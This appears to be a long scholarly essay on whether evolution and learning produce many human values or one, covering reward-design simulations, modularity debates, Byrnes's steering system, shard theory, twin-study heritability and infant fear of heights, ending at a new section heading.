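The best $y$ is the one for which accepting and rejecting are equally good, on average, when the agent is exactly undecided. If accepting were better on average in those cases, an agent with a slightly larger $y$ would do better, and if rejecting were better, an agent with a slightly smaller $y$ would. (The proof assumes that the true advantage of accepting never falls as the agent's estimate of it rises.) An agent that cares only about success has $y = 0$, which is best only if the two options really are equally good, on average, whenever the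 agent thinks they are.

In one of their examples, rejecting leads to success exactly a third of the time, but the agent doesn't know this, and its signal about rejecting is pure noise that can fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Accepting can have any probability of success between 0 and 1, and the agent sees this probability perfectly. If it takes both signals at face value, then

$$E[\Delta \mid \delta = t] = \tfrac{1}{6} + \tfrac{1}{2}t$$

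This is zero when $t = -\tfrac{1}{3}$, so the best $y$ is one third. An agent that wants only success succeeds 50 per cent of the time. If it also has the right amount of liking for accepting itself, it succeeds about 52.5 per cent of the time. An agent that knew the truth about rejecting would succeed about 55.6 per cent of the time, so the liking recovers a little under half of what the agent loses through ignorance.

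For a single situation, selection could improve the rule $\phi$ instead, and no extra liking would be necessary. But if the agent must use one rule in many situations that differ in $q$, a rule that removes the need for a liking in one of them will leave it in the others. Limiting the agent to one rule is obviously too strict as a description of humans, who can reason differently about snakes and about money. Samuelson and Swinkels reply that people face far more kinds of situation than they have ways of reasoning, which seems right.

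In this model a want corrects a mistake, so its strength needn't match the reproductive value of the thing wanted. People don't need a separate taste for courtship if they like sex and know that courtship leads to it. But a want can be almost irresistible when the agent's information is nearly worthless. If the true advantage of an option is $a + bt$ when the agent estimates it at $t$, then $b$ measures how far the estimate tracks the truth. The best strength for the want, $y$, is $a/b$, which grows without limit as $b$ shrinks towards zero. Samuelson and Swinkels suggest that this is why nobody can choose to go without blinking for long, or easily hold back a cough after swallowing water the wrong way.

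They explain the fear of snakes similarly. Suppose a snake-infested swamp kills one visitor in a thousand and leaves the rest unaware of any danger, while a poisonous mushroom kills two eaters in a thousand and makes the rest ill. The mushroom is more dangerous, but someone who wrongly thinks it safe will almost certainly get sick, survive, and stop eating it. Someone who makes the same mistake about the swamp will keep crossing it until a snake bites them. A stubborn fear is more useful against snakes than against the mushroom because experience won't correct the mistake about the swamp in time.

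Even the desire for a single thing can split into two values. A hunter probably knows fairly well whether today's hunt is too dangerous, but much less well whether he can safely skip a meal, since a famine may follow many good years. His beliefs should therefore have more influence on whether he goes hunting than on whether he eats a steak already in front of him. In one numerical example, the best design values eating steak at 1/8 and leaving an available steak uneaten at −1/4. The second value has no effect on a hunter who stays at home, but it makes a steak on the table much harder to refuse. Samuelson and Swinkels think this is why people put the cashews away before dinner. Robson and Samuelson (2011), in *The evolution of decision and experienced utility*, similarly argue that selection may have separated how much people want a thing when they choose it from how much they enjoy it afterwards.

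The model only partly supports the plurality claim, because its agents always want success as well. Samuelson and Swinkels note that placing no value on success would harm an agent. They explain why an agent would want other things in addition to reproduction, but not why most people hardly want inclusive fitness at all. The model's agents resemble real people only when their estimates of reproductive consequences are so poor that $y$ settles nearly every decision. Our ancestors' estimates were probably that poor for most purposes.

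The case is weaker for reasoning backwards from a want to its usefulness. On this proposal, a pregnant woman who craves pickles and ice cream should take the craving as some evidence that they are good for her. However, a craving can come from custom or advertising, and she can't use the model to work out which of her cravings selection produced.

### The best reward for a limited learner

In a computer simulation, researchers can define fitness and then look for the reward signal that leads a learner to the highest fitness. Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010) did this in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, using a simulated animal on a six-by-six grid with boxes in two of the four corners. A closed box always held food, but the food escaped unless the animal opened the box and ate on the next step. An open box had a one in ten chance of closing at each step. The animal's fitness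 was the number of meals it ate in a life of 10,000 steps.

The animal learned by Q-learning, a standard method that keeps a running estimate of how much future reward each action will bring in each situation. The researchers tried about 54,000 reward signals, which could depend on whether the animal was hungry and on whether each box was closed, open or just opening. They used 200 sampled environments, which differed in where the boxes stood.

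The best reward signal found produced more meals than any signal of the obvious kind, which rewards fitness itself by giving a high number for a meal and the same low number for everything else. The best signal gave the animal 0.7 for having just eaten with both boxes open, and 0.3 for having just eaten with only one open. It also gave a hungry animal 0.1 or 0.2 when a box was opening, although opening a box doesn't feed the animal. Animals with the best fitness-based reward mostly waited beside one box for it to close, while those with the best reward of all ran back and forth between the boxes. Running back and forth usually brought more meals, because the trip took fewer than ten steps on average and a box took about ten steps to close.

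In another version, the animals lived for 20,000 steps, but there was no food for the first half. With a fitness-based reward, every step of that first half was equally bad. The best reward made the ordinary state of hunger worth −0.05 and the moment of opening a box worth −0.01. This small difference was enough to make the animals play with the boxes, so by the time food appeared, they knew where the boxes were and how to reach them. Some reward signals made the taste for play too strong, and those animals kept both boxes open for even more of their lives but didn't take the time to eat.

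Part of this result is true by definition. The fitness-based rewards were among the candidates, so the best candidate couldn't do worse than they did. The researchers also chose the rate at which boxes closed so that running between them would be worthwhile. The experiment still shows that the best reward can do better than a fitness-based one, and that it can include something recognisable as play. The advantage depends on the learner's limits. With unlimited experience, Q-learning approaches the best behaviour for whatever reward it has, so a reward for opening boxes should add little in a sufficiently long life.

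The simulated animal had no modules, only one learning method and one reward signal to increase, and the best version of that signal still rewarded things other than meals. The defender may therefore be right that evolved minds tend to have many values, but a learner with a short life and a hard task is enough to explain this without modules.

Real animals also seem to want more than their bodily needs would suggest. Monkeys work for hours on mechanical puzzles without any other reward. Hungry rats sometimes explore an unfamiliar space instead of eating, and rats will even cross an electrified grid to reach somewhere new. The psychologist Clark Hull traced all motivation to needs such as hunger, thirst and sex, and to things an animal had learned to associate with meeting them. As Singh and colleagues recount, most psychologists came to think that his theory could not explain such exploration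 and play. Children explore very soon after birth, before they have had much chance to learn that exploring leads to food. Exploration also stays attractive when food doesn't follow it, whereas a learned reward usually fades unless the original reward keeps coming. This suggests curiosity is a final value, although it surely helped ancestors to find food.

Singh and colleagues picked the best reward themselves. *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution* (Ackley and Littman, 1992) describes an earlier simulation that left this to selection. Its simulated organisms had to survive and reproduce in an artificial world without being given a score. Each organism inherited a small neural network that rated how good its current situation was and stayed the same throughout its life. A second network chose the organism's actions, and learning made an action more likely if the rating had gone up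 afterwards. Selection could therefore change what the organisms rated as good as well as what they did.

Ackley and Littman compared these organisms with others that could only evolve or only learn. Populations that could do both survived to the end of the simulation most often. *Learning and evolution*, a discussion of such experiments, gives a plausible reason. An animal's senses constantly supply a great deal of information, but it shows only very indirectly how well the animal is doing. Selection may be able to turn this information into a signal from which the animal can learn. The result shows that a learner can do well with inherited standards that nobody designed. It does not show that many standards are better than one, because a single inherited rating could combine any number of them.

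### Consistency and the single function

A mind that starts with many values might not keep them, and one reason is the pressure to be consistent. Suppose a man prefers a concert to a film, a film to a dinner, and a dinner to a concert, and will pay a pound each time he swaps a ticket for one he prefers. If he starts with the dinner, he will pay for the film, then for the concert, and then for the dinner again, which leaves him with the same ticket and three pounds less. Economists and philosophers use arguments like this to show that a rational agent should have consistent preferences. Under some further assumptions, an agent with consistent preferences acts as if it were maximising a single utility function.

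In the comments on Muehlhauser and Goertzel's dialogue, one reader argued that Goertzel's AGI design, OpenCog, had no single unified goal. It consisted of dozens of reasoning processes, each with its own standards, and a planned extension would let these processes assess one another. The reader thought a mind of this kind would reject a paperclip or Mickey Mouse goal as pointless. Someone replied that the result was "still one function", even if a complicated one.

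That may be true, but one function needn't mean one value. Suppose that a woman has ten hours a week to divide between her friends and her music, and let $a$ and $b$ be the hours she gives to each. Here are two utility functions she could have:

$$U_1 = 3\ln a + 2\ln b, \qquad U_2 = 3a + 2b$$

She does best under $U_1$ by spending six hours with her friends and four on music, and under $U_2$ by spending all ten hours with her friends. Both functions are consistent and place final value on two things, but in $U_1$ each additional hour counts for less than the one before. An agent with several values can therefore behave as if it had only one, but consistency doesn't force it to. Human enjoyment of most things seems to diminish like this, which is probably one reason people's lives contain more than one kind of good.

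### Values that absorb other values

A desire for simplicity might unify an agent's values, which consistency cannot do. In *Value systematization*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo (2023) described a process in which an agent comes to see its existing values as special cases of a simpler and broader one. His clearest example is the utilitarian, who starts with much the same moral intuitions as other people and ends up caring mainly about total welfare. The utilitarian then values honesty and fairness only insofar as they increase welfare. Ngo also thinks many Westerners have reduced most of morality to avoiding harm. They are much less likely than other people to condemn a shocking act that harms nobody, such as eating a dead person who had consented.

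An agent's tendency to preserve its existing values and goals, which Ngo calls conservatism, works against simplicity. Utilitarianism is simple, but most people find some of its implications unacceptable, so it attracts mainly those who care a lot about simplicity. Outside morality, the urge to simplify is weak, and hardly anyone tries to derive their tastes in food from one principle.

Ngo also describes the opposite process, in which values become narrower. Someone who begins by valuing friendship in general may end up caring mostly about a few particular friends. The two processes can also work together. If an agent has brought all its values except one under a single broader value, it can make the whole set much simpler by dropping the remaining one instead of including it. Ngo offers these cases as illustrations and admits that his account is vague. He is mainly interested in what might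 happen to the values of AI systems, and he has no measurements of how often people's values change in either way.

The distinction between systematising beliefs and systematising values applies to the 2012 exchange. One of Ngo's examples of a systematised belief is evolutionary theory, which explains most animal behaviour through traits that raised fitness. The defender's remark about "fragmentary subvalues of one value" is a similar belief. Systematising one's values to match that belief would mean caring about friends only as part of caring about reproduction.

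Few people who thought about their values would choose to make reproduction their only final value. They would have to give up caring for an adopted child for its own sake, along with music and any friendship that didn't lead to descendants. Welfare is about as simple a value as reproduction and preserves far more of what people already want. Ngo similarly argues that an AI with fairly ordinary goals would be reluctant to replace them with an absurdly simple one, because the new goal would seem alien and undesirable to the AI.

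Greater intelligence hasn't had this effect on our species so far. Another reader of Muehlhauser and Goertzel's dialogue wondered what someone who knew only chimpanzees would have predicted about the chimpanzees' clever descendants. That person might have expected efficient ways of mating, such as arranged marriage, and efficient contests for dominance, such as boxing with gloves, but probably not composers and hermits.

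### Reproduction as an explicit goal

Selection could still lead people to value reproduction directly, even though reflection has not. The defender made a partial exception for "make more of myself", and the economist Robin Hanson expects that our descendants will eventually value reproduction directly. If separate wants make up for a lack of knowledge, as in Samuelson and Swinkels's model, they should become less useful as knowledge improves. A person who wants only descendants now knows how to have them, and can use sperm banks and fertility clinics.

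Small differences add up quickly. Imagine two lineages that begin with equal numbers. One puts all its effort into copying itself and doubles every generation. The other spends some effort on films and friendship, leaves 5 per cent fewer offspring, and multiplies by 1.9. After 100 generations the ratio between them is

$$\left(\frac{2}{1.9}\right)^{100} \approx 169$$

With unlimited room, the slower lineage would still have more than $10^{27}$ members for each founder. The ratio threatens the slower lineage when the two compete for the same space. In a world with room for eight billion individuals, the slower lineage's share would fall below one individual after about 445 generations, or around 11,000 years at 25 years per generation.

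Only the number of offspring matters in this calculation, whatever the parents' motives. The Amish population of North America has doubled roughly every twenty years, and the usual explanation is that Amish families are large and most of the children stay. Their reasons have to do with religion and a way of life, not with spreading their genes. A direct desire to reproduce has an advantage only if it leads to more offspring than other motives do.

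An agent that can plan can copy itself a lot without valuing copying for its own sake. Suppose an agent wants nothing except images of Mickey Mouse. It can work out that $2^{100}$ copies of itself will make far more images than one would, so it should double every generation and start making images only when there is no more room to expand. Until then it grows exactly as fast as a lineage that values only copying, so selection can't favour either. Waiting also serves the agent's own goal, because spending 5 per cent of its effort on images all along would make its population 169 times smaller after 100 generations. On this argument, "make more of myself" is special as a means to almost any large ambition, but not as a final value.

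But the delay creates a problem because copying is not perfect. If one copy in a hundred has a different final goal each generation, only 37 per cent of the lineage will still want Mickey Mouse images after 100 generations. Selection won't remove the altered copies as long as they keep copying themselves at the full rate, since the images don't affect how many offspring a copy has until the end. It will remove copies that start making images too early. A desire to copy oneself for its own sake is more secure, because an error that weakens it usually reduces the number of offspring, so selection removes the error. When expansion is due to stop, any copies that still prefer to multiply will also have an advantage over those that turn to making images.

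How serious this is depends on the error rate. With one altered copy in a thousand, about 90 per cent of the lineage would keep the original goal for 100 generations, and with one in a million, 99.99 per cent would. Parents can't pass on their goals that reliably, but a digital mind might, because it could compare each copy with the original and delete any that differed. A copy might still change its goals later through learning, which a comparison at the start would miss. Altered copies also needn't value reproduction itself, since they could have any goal that still led them to copy themselves first. The mutation argument therefore shows that other final values tend to decay over a long delay, but it doesn't show that a direct desire to reproduce always replaces them.

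An agent that valued reproduction directly would have to decide what counted as more of itself, such as copies of its genes, minds with its memories, or children who shared its way of life. Once people can edit genomes or copy minds, they can achieve one of these goals without the others. Ngo mentions a related difficulty, that there is no clear way to work out what evolution "would have wanted" for the future of humanity. The defender's exception could therefore describe many different values.

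Hanson's expectation also requires strong competition. According to a commenter on the dialogue, Hanson thought that much of what Westerners regard as moral progress depends on wealth and weak competition. He expected machine minds to copy themselves so fast that most would again live close to subsistence, and he thought much of that progress would then collapse. The commenter used "slack" to mean resources that agents can spend as they like because they don't need them to compete. Without slack, a lineage that spends 5 per cent of its effort on films and friendship has to give them up or disappear, unless they help it compete. Another commenter replied that Hanson assumed coordination would be hard, and that a large enough government could set the level of competition. If it held every lineage to the same rate of growth, a lineage could spend its remaining resources on films without falling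 behind.

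## What modules are and where values enter the brain

The defender in the 2012 exchange attributed people's many values to their many modules. Psychologists and philosophers have disagreed since the 1980s about whether the human mind consists of modules, and much of that disagreement is about what "module" means.

### Three definitions

The strictest definition of a module comes from the philosopher Jerry Fodor's 1983 book on the subject. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009) explains that Fodor listed nine typical features of a module and treated one of them, informational encapsulation, as more or less essential. An encapsulated system uses only its own input and its own store of information, whatever else the person knows. Visual illusions are the standard example. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length end in arrowheads that point in opposite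 directions, and one line looks longer even after the viewer has measured both. Fodor's modules also work automatically and fast, usually within half a second, and brain damage can disable one while sparing the others, as when someone loses the ability to see motion and little else.

Fodor thought that perception and language worked like this. He called them input systems because they turn signals from the senses into a guess about what is out there. He did not think that reasoning and planning were modular, because anything a person knows could be relevant to deciding what to believe, even botany to a question in astronomy, and a sealed-off system couldn't draw on all of that knowledge. So in Fodor's picture, modules supply information about the world, and people use non-modular reasoning to decide what to do about it.

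Even perception may be less sealed off than he thought. When experimenters replaced the first sound of a word with a cough, listeners heard "wheel" if the sentence went on to mention an axle and "peel" if it mentioned an orange. Hunter-gatherers from the Kalahari hardly experience the Müller-Lyer illusion, so upbringing seems to affect it. Other apparent effects on perception may be errors of judgement. People who had thrown a heavy ball at a target gave larger estimates of its distance than people who had thrown a light one, but the difference disappeared in a later study whose participants were told to report only how far away the target looked.

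Evolutionary psychologists use the word "module" more broadly, for any program that evolved to solve a recurring problem. Cosmides and Tooby (1994), in *Origins of domain specificity*, illustrate the advantage of having many such programs with the alarm calls of vervet monkeys. A vervet should climb a tree to escape a leopard, look up or dive into a bush to escape an eagle, and stand on its hind legs and search the grass when a snake is nearby. Vervets have a different call for each predator. A single all-purpose alarm would be much less useful, because the monkeys that heard it wouldn't know how to respond.

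Samuels (1998), in *Evolutionary Psychology and the Massive Modularity Hypothesis*, reconstructed what evolutionary psychologists usually mean by a module and called it a Darwinian module. It is a computational mechanism that is innate, shared by all normal humans, shaped by selection, and dedicated to a limited class of problems. It doesn't have to be encapsulated. Samuels reports that Cosmides and Tooby have likened the mind to "a confederation of hundreds or thousands of functionally dedicated computers". Their examples include recognising objects and learning a language, but also choosing a mate and avoiding incest, so some of these modules, unlike Fodor's input systems, contain desires.

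The loosest of the three definitions comes from Barrett and Kurzban's *Modularity in Cognition* (2006), which defines a module as a mechanism specialised for some function. They compare the mind to the body, where the skin, the liver and the eyes are all specialised organs but share no useful checklist of features. A specialised mechanism accepts only inputs in a certain format, whatever their subject. A system for judging the number of things in a scene, for example, needs the brain to have already divided the scene into separate objects. It would presumably work as well on aeroplanes as on antelopes, although it can't have evolved for aeroplanes. Barrett and Kurzban also count the short-term store called working memory as a module, and think it more useful to ask what a system does than whether it is modular.

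Working memory is useful for any goal, so a module in this sense can be the kind the questioner in the 2012 exchange meant. The defender's reproductive modules are closer to Darwinian modules.

### Whether the dispute is only about words

Pietraszewski and Wertz (2021), in *Why Evolutionary Psychology Should Abandon Modularity*, argue that the two sides have spent decades describing different things. One can describe vanilla ice cream by its taste, by the structure of the vanillin molecule, or by the physics of that molecule's particles. All three descriptions are correct, and leaving out the taste doesn't make a drawing of the molecule incomplete. Similarly, one can describe a mind as a person who believes, wants and pays attention (the intentional level), as a set of mechanisms that turn inputs into outputs (the functional level), or as cells and chemistry (the implementational level).

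Pietraszewski and Wertz read Fodor as working at the intentional level. Calling vision encapsulated means it is cut off from what *you* know, which assumes a "you" in whom all the rest of the mind's information comes together. No such "you" exists at the functional level. Every mechanism takes some inputs and not others, so every mechanism is equally encapsulated and the word no longer distinguishes anything. Evolutionary psychologists work at the functional level, so they can accept that a supposed module fails Fodor's test without giving up their view. Pietraszewski and Wertz conclude that psychologists should stop using the word "module" unless they make the level clear. They also call the claim that the mind consists of modules "boringly axiomatic" if modules are evolved functions and their side effects, because the claim then follows from natural selection.

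Egeland (2024), in *Making sense of the modularity debate*, accepts that people have used the word "modularity" inconsistently but denies that this explains the dispute. He points out that many writers on both sides use it to mean domain specificity, the property of working on a narrow range of information, rather than encapsulation or mere function. Even Barrett and Kurzban regard domain specificity as a necessary consequence of specialisation. Whether all evolved mechanisms are narrow is a question of fact. Nobody can derive a mind full of narrow mechanisms from an equation that describes how selection changes a trait, as one can derive Hamilton's rule with few further assumptions.

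Most intelligence researchers believe in a general ability that contributes to performance on many kinds of task, while many evolutionary psychologists favour a set of independent abilities. These views can lead to different predictions about whether people who do well on one kind of test will tend to do well on others, so test results could bear on which view is right. Egeland also cites an argument by Daniel Nettle and Thom Scott-Phillips that theorists may divide evolutionary problems into topics such as cooperation and mating even if the mind is not divided that way.

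Egeland's argument is the stronger one here. Still, specialised behaviour is weak evidence for specialised machinery. Samuels notes that a general-purpose computer can run both a word processor and Tetris. He proposes a "library model", in which people inherit specialised bodies of knowledge and use them with more general machinery. Learning can also produce specialisation that nobody inherited. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a patch of the brain that researchers once thought was dedicated to faces also becomes active when people look at cars and birds. Literate adults have a region that responds especially to written words, although writing is too recent for natural selection to have built one.

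### Could a general learner find out what raises fitness?

Cosmides and Tooby have a stronger argument than the one from efficiency. They claim that a mind with only general-purpose mechanisms could not have evolved, because it couldn't have solved the problems our ancestors must have solved.

Learning by trial and error requires some definition of error. If a general learner worked out that sex leads to offspring and had sex at every opportunity, it would sometimes do so with close relatives, which tends to produce unhealthy children. If it learned to avoid sex with relatives and then avoided them in everything else, that would also be a mistake, since Hamilton's rule often favours helping them. In an exchange, the error is to give something and get nothing back, while near a hungry lion it is to stay within reach. Cosmides and Tooby conclude that no single standard of success corresponds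 to fitness across all these domains, and that there must be as many specialised mechanisms as there are incompatible standards.

They give two more reasons. The first, which extends Robson's point about meals and births, is that a behavior's effect on fitness often shows up only in statistics over many generations, so no individual could learn it in one lifetime. The second is that a learner without built-in guidance would face far too many possible actions and conclusions to try them all.

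In reinforcement learning, however, a learner needs only a reward signal. It doesn't have to discover what raises fitness, because selection can shape that signal over many generations that an individual never sees. The signal can also vary with the situation. It can be positive for feeding a sister and negative for sex with her, because it can depend on the act as well as the person. In 2015, researchers at the AI company DeepMind reported that a single learning method had learned to play 49 different Atari games, after being trained separately on each one using the game's score. The same method learned both a boxing game and a driving game, although what counted as an error in one had little to do with what counted as an error in the other.

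This reply answers the claim that learning must consist of many separate mechanisms, but it leaves the reward signal to be explained. A reward signal that is different for sisters requires information about who is a sister. In 2007 Debra Lieberman, Tooby and Cosmides reported two cues that people seem to use: whether they saw their mother care for the other child as a newborn, and how long the two lived together as children. Both cues predicted how much people did for a sibling and how disgusting they found the idea of sex with that sibling. A simple estimate of kinship apparently increases both the motive to help and the aversion to sex. It is hard to see how a child could learn to make such an estimate without already having some reason to treat kin differently, so the mechanism that makes it is probably specialised in every sense except Fodor's.

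The problem of too many possibilities looks less serious than it did in 1994. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a system can have access to all its information without searching through all of it. Language models learn grammar with a general learning method, but they need far more text than any child hears, so they don't show that children learn grammar that way. But Cosmides and Tooby's claim that general mechanisms fail "at a minimum" on any problem that involves motivation still holds.

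### Why abilities need something to score outcomes

Imagine an agent that can predict the outcome of anything it might do. Write $f(a)$ for the outcome it predicts from action $a$, and $u$ for a score that it gives to outcomes. It picks

$$a^* = \arg\max_a\, u(f(a))$$

Vision, physics, language and calculus all make $f$ more accurate. If we replace $u$ with $-u$, the agent knows exactly what it knew before but does the opposite of what it would have done. Someone who knows where the lions sleep can use that knowledge to avoid them or to hunt them. Without $u$, the agent has no basis for choosing one action over another, however good its predictions are.

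The generation claim, that modules useful for any goal could produce something like human values by themselves, is therefore false as it stands. Abilities that serve every goal equally don't supply a goal, so something else has to score outcomes. A weaker version of the claim, in which general abilities and a fairly simple score together produce a rich set of wants, might well be true.

One could object that learning already involves a score, because a system that learns to predict has to measure its own errors. The neuroscientist Karl Friston has argued that both perception and action serve to reduce an organism's surprise. Critics answered that such an organism should find a dark, silent room and stay there, since nothing there would surprise it. Friston replied that animals expect to be in certain states, such as fed and warm, so starving in a dark room would be very surprising. That reply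 seems fair, but an expectation that makes an animal look for food functions as a value. Hunger makes the animal change the world to fit the expectation, whereas an ordinary learner would just expect less food.

### Byrnes's learning and steering systems

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes has a proposal about where the score comes from. He divides the brain into two systems. The learning system consists of the cortex, the cerebellum and some other regions, which make up about 96 per cent of the brain's volume. He thinks it starts life with no useful content, like an untrained neural network, and learns everything it comes to contain. The steering system, mainly the hypothalamus and the brainstem, contains inborn circuits for things like hunger, pain and fear.

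Fear of spiders is an example. The brainstem has its own visual region, the superior colliculus. In Byrnes's account, this region compares what is in view with an inherited template, something like a small, dark, scuttling blob. A match sets off an alarm that makes the heart race. Meanwhile, the learning system builds a much richer picture of the room, including the spider, and learns that the alarm tends to come with spiders. After that, a cobweb or the word "tarantula" can set off the alarm, though neither matches the template. The person can also make plans, such as checking their boots for spiders.

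The steering circuits have almost no information of their own about anything complicated. Nothing in the brainstem registers that a person is in debt or has just been promoted. The learning system has to supply this information in a form the steering circuits can use, which Byrnes thinks is mostly a forecast of how those circuits are about to react. The circuits then often produce the predicted reaction, so the forecast can be self-fulfilling. A man who expects to panic in a lift panics because he expects to, and then takes the panic as proof that lifts are dangerous. Two people with identical steering circuits could therefore end up with quite different and equally stable fears.

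Some evidence supports the division. Babies born without most of the cortex still look pleased when they taste something sweet and grimace at something bitter, so the liking doesn't depend on the part of the brain that learns about cakes. Other evidence suggests that the cortex is flexible. When researchers rerouted nerves from the eyes of newborn ferrets to the part of the brain that normally handles hearing, that part came to respond to sights. But each area of the cortex takes on much the same job in nearly everybody, so the cortex is not uniform at birth. Byrnes can accept this, because genes could determine which inputs reach each area and how fast it learns without supplying any knowledge. The evidence doesn't establish his stronger claim that there is no inherited content anywhere in the cortex, and many neuroscientists would reject it.

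### Shard theory

In 2022 Quintin Pope and Alex Turner, who also work on AI safety, proposed a related account called shard theory. They assumed that the cortex starts out close to blank, that it learns to predict sensory input, and that inborn circuits produce rewards that strengthen whatever led to them.

Pope and Turner's main example is a baby with some juice. The baby flails and happens to get some in its mouth, and the sugar triggers a reward. The reward strengthens the impulses active just before it, such as reaching when juice is in view. Later, when the child understands more of the world, the same pull toward juice starts to affect its plans, and it walks to the kitchen because the juice is there. They call a learned influence like this a shard. A shard is most active in situations like the ones that strengthened it. An adult has many shards, which push for and against plans in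 something like a negotiation.

In this account, the child comes to want juice rather than reward. Reward built the want, but the child needn't have any idea of it. Selection for inclusive fitness similarly produced a taste for sugar, though over many generations rather than within one lifetime. The account also explains why a person might refuse a drug that promised enormous pleasure. Their existing shards for friends, work and so on weigh against a plan that would lead them to neglect all of these.

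Turner also argues that genes can't specify where a learned concept will be in the brain. They can lay down a nerve from the tongue to a reward circuit because everyone's tongue is in much the same place. But a person's concept of death, or of fairness, forms during their life, in connections that differ from one brain to another. If this is right, genes can't directly wire in human values that involve complicated concepts.

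This conflicts with the view of Tooby and Cosmides, who think that selection built perhaps thousands of concepts into the mind, including enemy, leader and free-rider. They argue against the blank-slate view, in which the mind is like a video camera that adds nothing of its own to what it records.

Turner's argument seems correct about direct wiring, but genes can also shape concepts indirectly. A newly hatched gosling follows the first suitable moving thing it sees and learns what that thing looks like. Its genes contain this rule, not a picture of its mother. The rule nearly always leads the gosling to her, but goslings followed the zoologist Konrad Lorenz when he was there instead. Byrnes's spider template and the cues for kinship work similarly. Some entries on Tooby and Cosmides's list could also be rules that train a concept without containing it. Such a rule is much harder to imagine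 for fairness than for one's mother.

Byrnes agrees with most of this, and the two accounts differ partly in emphasis. He thinks the steering circuits are active throughout life, so a want tends to weaken once it no longer leads to anything those circuits respond to. Pope and Turner give more weight to a person's history and to how existing values persist by leading the person to avoid experiences that would change them.

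### What the heritability of values shows

The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller criticised shard theory soon after it appeared. Behaviour geneticists have found that political attitudes, religiousness and many other values are heritable, and Miller argued that we would not expect this if people built their values by reinforcement from a nearly blank start. He added that the heritability of many traits increases with age, even though older people have had more experiences to make them different.

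Heritability is the share of the variation in a trait, within some population, that goes with genetic differences between its members. The usual way to estimate it is to compare identical twins, who have practically all their genes in common, with fraternal twins, who on average share half of the genes that vary between people. Let $r_{MZ}$ be the correlation between identical twins on some measure and $r_{DZ}$ the correlation between fraternal twins. If both kinds of twin have equally similar upbringings and the effects of genes simply add up, then

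$$h^2 = 2(r_{MZ} - r_{DZ}), \qquad c^2 = 2r_{DZ} - r_{MZ}, \qquad e^2 = 1 - r_{MZ}$$

where $h^2$ is the heritability, $c^2$ is the share that goes with growing up in the same family, and $e^2$ is everything else, including errors of measurement. If the correlations were 0.6 and 0.4, for example, the heritability would be 40 per cent, the family's share 20 per cent and the remainder 40 per cent.

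The largest meta-analysis of twin studies, which Tinca Polderman and colleagues published in 2015, covered nearly 18,000 traits. Average heritability was 49 per cent, and the shared family environment accounted for 17 per cent. In 2014, Peter Hatemi and colleagues combined data on the political attitudes of more than 12,000 pairs of twins from five democracies, and put the genetic share at an average of about 40 per cent. These estimates depend on assumptions about how people choose partners and how twins are treated. Husbands and wives tend to have similar politics, which makes fraternal twins more alike genetically than researchers assume when they calculate heritability, so the estimates come out too low. If parents and friends treat identical twins more alike than fraternal ones, the estimates come out too high. But only very large errors would reduce the genetic share to zero.

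A heritability of 40 per cent doesn't mean that genes produce 40 per cent of anybody's politics, or show how genes have their effect. The sociologist Christopher Jencks imagined a country that refuses to send red-haired children to school. Illiteracy there would be highly heritable, through genes for hair colour. Conversely, genes are essential to growing ten fingers, but the number of fingers has a very low heritability, because most people with fewer than ten have lost some in accidents.

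The figures therefore measure differences between people, and we can learn very little from them about values that everyone shares. Nearly all humans like sweet things from birth, but cats don't, because one of the genes for their sweet receptor is broken. So a gene can determine whether an animal has a value, but a study of human twins would never detect this, because almost every human has a working copy of the gene.

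Miller's evidence rules out a version of shard theory in which everyone starts with the same reward circuits and the same way of learning, but Pope and Turner's theory doesn't depend on that assumption. People differ genetically in how strongly they react to pain, novelty or disapproval, and these differences in reward would produce different shards. Any theory has to explain genetic effects on political attitudes in a similar way. Selection can't have given anyone a gene for opposing nuclear power, so genes must affect such opinions through something more general, such as temperament, ability or how other people respond to one's looks.

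The effect of age is similarly ambiguous. In an earlier study by Hatemi, genetic differences had little influence on the political attitudes of children and teenagers, but their influence appeared at around age twenty among those who had left home. Genes may have more influence once parents control less of daily life. But young adults also choose friends and jobs, largely to suit their temperaments, which then reinforce some attitudes more than others.

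However, if shard theory can explain any heritability by supposing that reward circuits differ, no heritability figure can count against it. A better test would be to measure how strongly people react to simple rewards and punishments, and see whether this explains the values that identical twins share. If these reactions and differences in how people learn explained hardly any of those values, that would be strong evidence against shard theory.

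### Where a fear of heights comes from

The two accounts would explain fear of heights differently. If Byrnes is right, the steering system could get its own signals from the eyes and the inner ear's balance organs, and trigger fear when they indicate a drop. The learning system would then connect that fear with ladders, balconies and films about climbers. In shard theory, the fear could come from tumbles, near misses and parents' shrieks, each of which strengthens the impulse to back away from an edge.

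In 1960 Eleanor Gibson and Richard Walk reported an experiment with a "visual cliff", a sheet of strong glass with a patterned surface just beneath it on one side and a drop beneath it on the other. They placed 36 babies aged between six and fourteen months on a board between the two sides, and 27 moved off it. All 27 crawled onto the shallow side at least once, and only three crept out over the drop. Newly hatched chicks, which could hardly have learned from falling, also avoided the drop. But the human babies could already crawl, so they had had plenty of time to learn.

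Joseph Campos and colleagues later lowered babies of the same age towards the glass. Over the deep side, heart rates sped up in babies who had been crawling for some time, but not in those who couldn't crawl yet. Babies who couldn't crawl but had used wheeled walkers reacted like the crawlers. This suggests that human babies don't start with a fully formed fear of drops in the brainstem.

Falls don't seem to explain the fear of heights either. In a study that followed children in New Zealand, those who had been injured in a fall between the ages of five and nine were less likely than others to fear heights at eighteen. This counts somewhat against the simplest reinforcement account, though fearless children probably climb more and so fall more. Campos suggested that a baby who moves about learns to expect the ground to stream past its eyes in step with the motion its balance organs sense.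 At the edge of a drop, the distant floor hardly seems to move, and the mismatch makes the baby wary. If so, the baby learns the expectation from experience but has an inborn alarm reaction to the mismatch, which fits Byrnes's account fairly well.

Karen Adolph, who has tested babies on slopes and gaps, doubts that they are afraid of heights at all. Experienced crawlers learn to refuse slopes that are too steep for them. When the same babies begin to walk, they step straight over the edge of slopes they would have refused a few weeks earlier, and they need months of walking to learn caution again. They often seem cheerful at the edge. Adolph thinks they are learning what their bodies can do in each posture. A baby who can tell that it would fall, and who already dislikes falling, has enough reason to stay where it is without being afraid of heights.

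## Could general learning produce humour and a taste for films?

General-purpose mental modules can serve any goal but can't supply one, so the claim that they could produce human values works only if the mind also has some kind of reward. The claim is strongest if that reward is for learning itself, because learning helps with almost any goal. Humour and films are good test cases because neither provides food or shelter, and both depend on following what is happening and noticing when something unexpected happens.

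### A reward for compression

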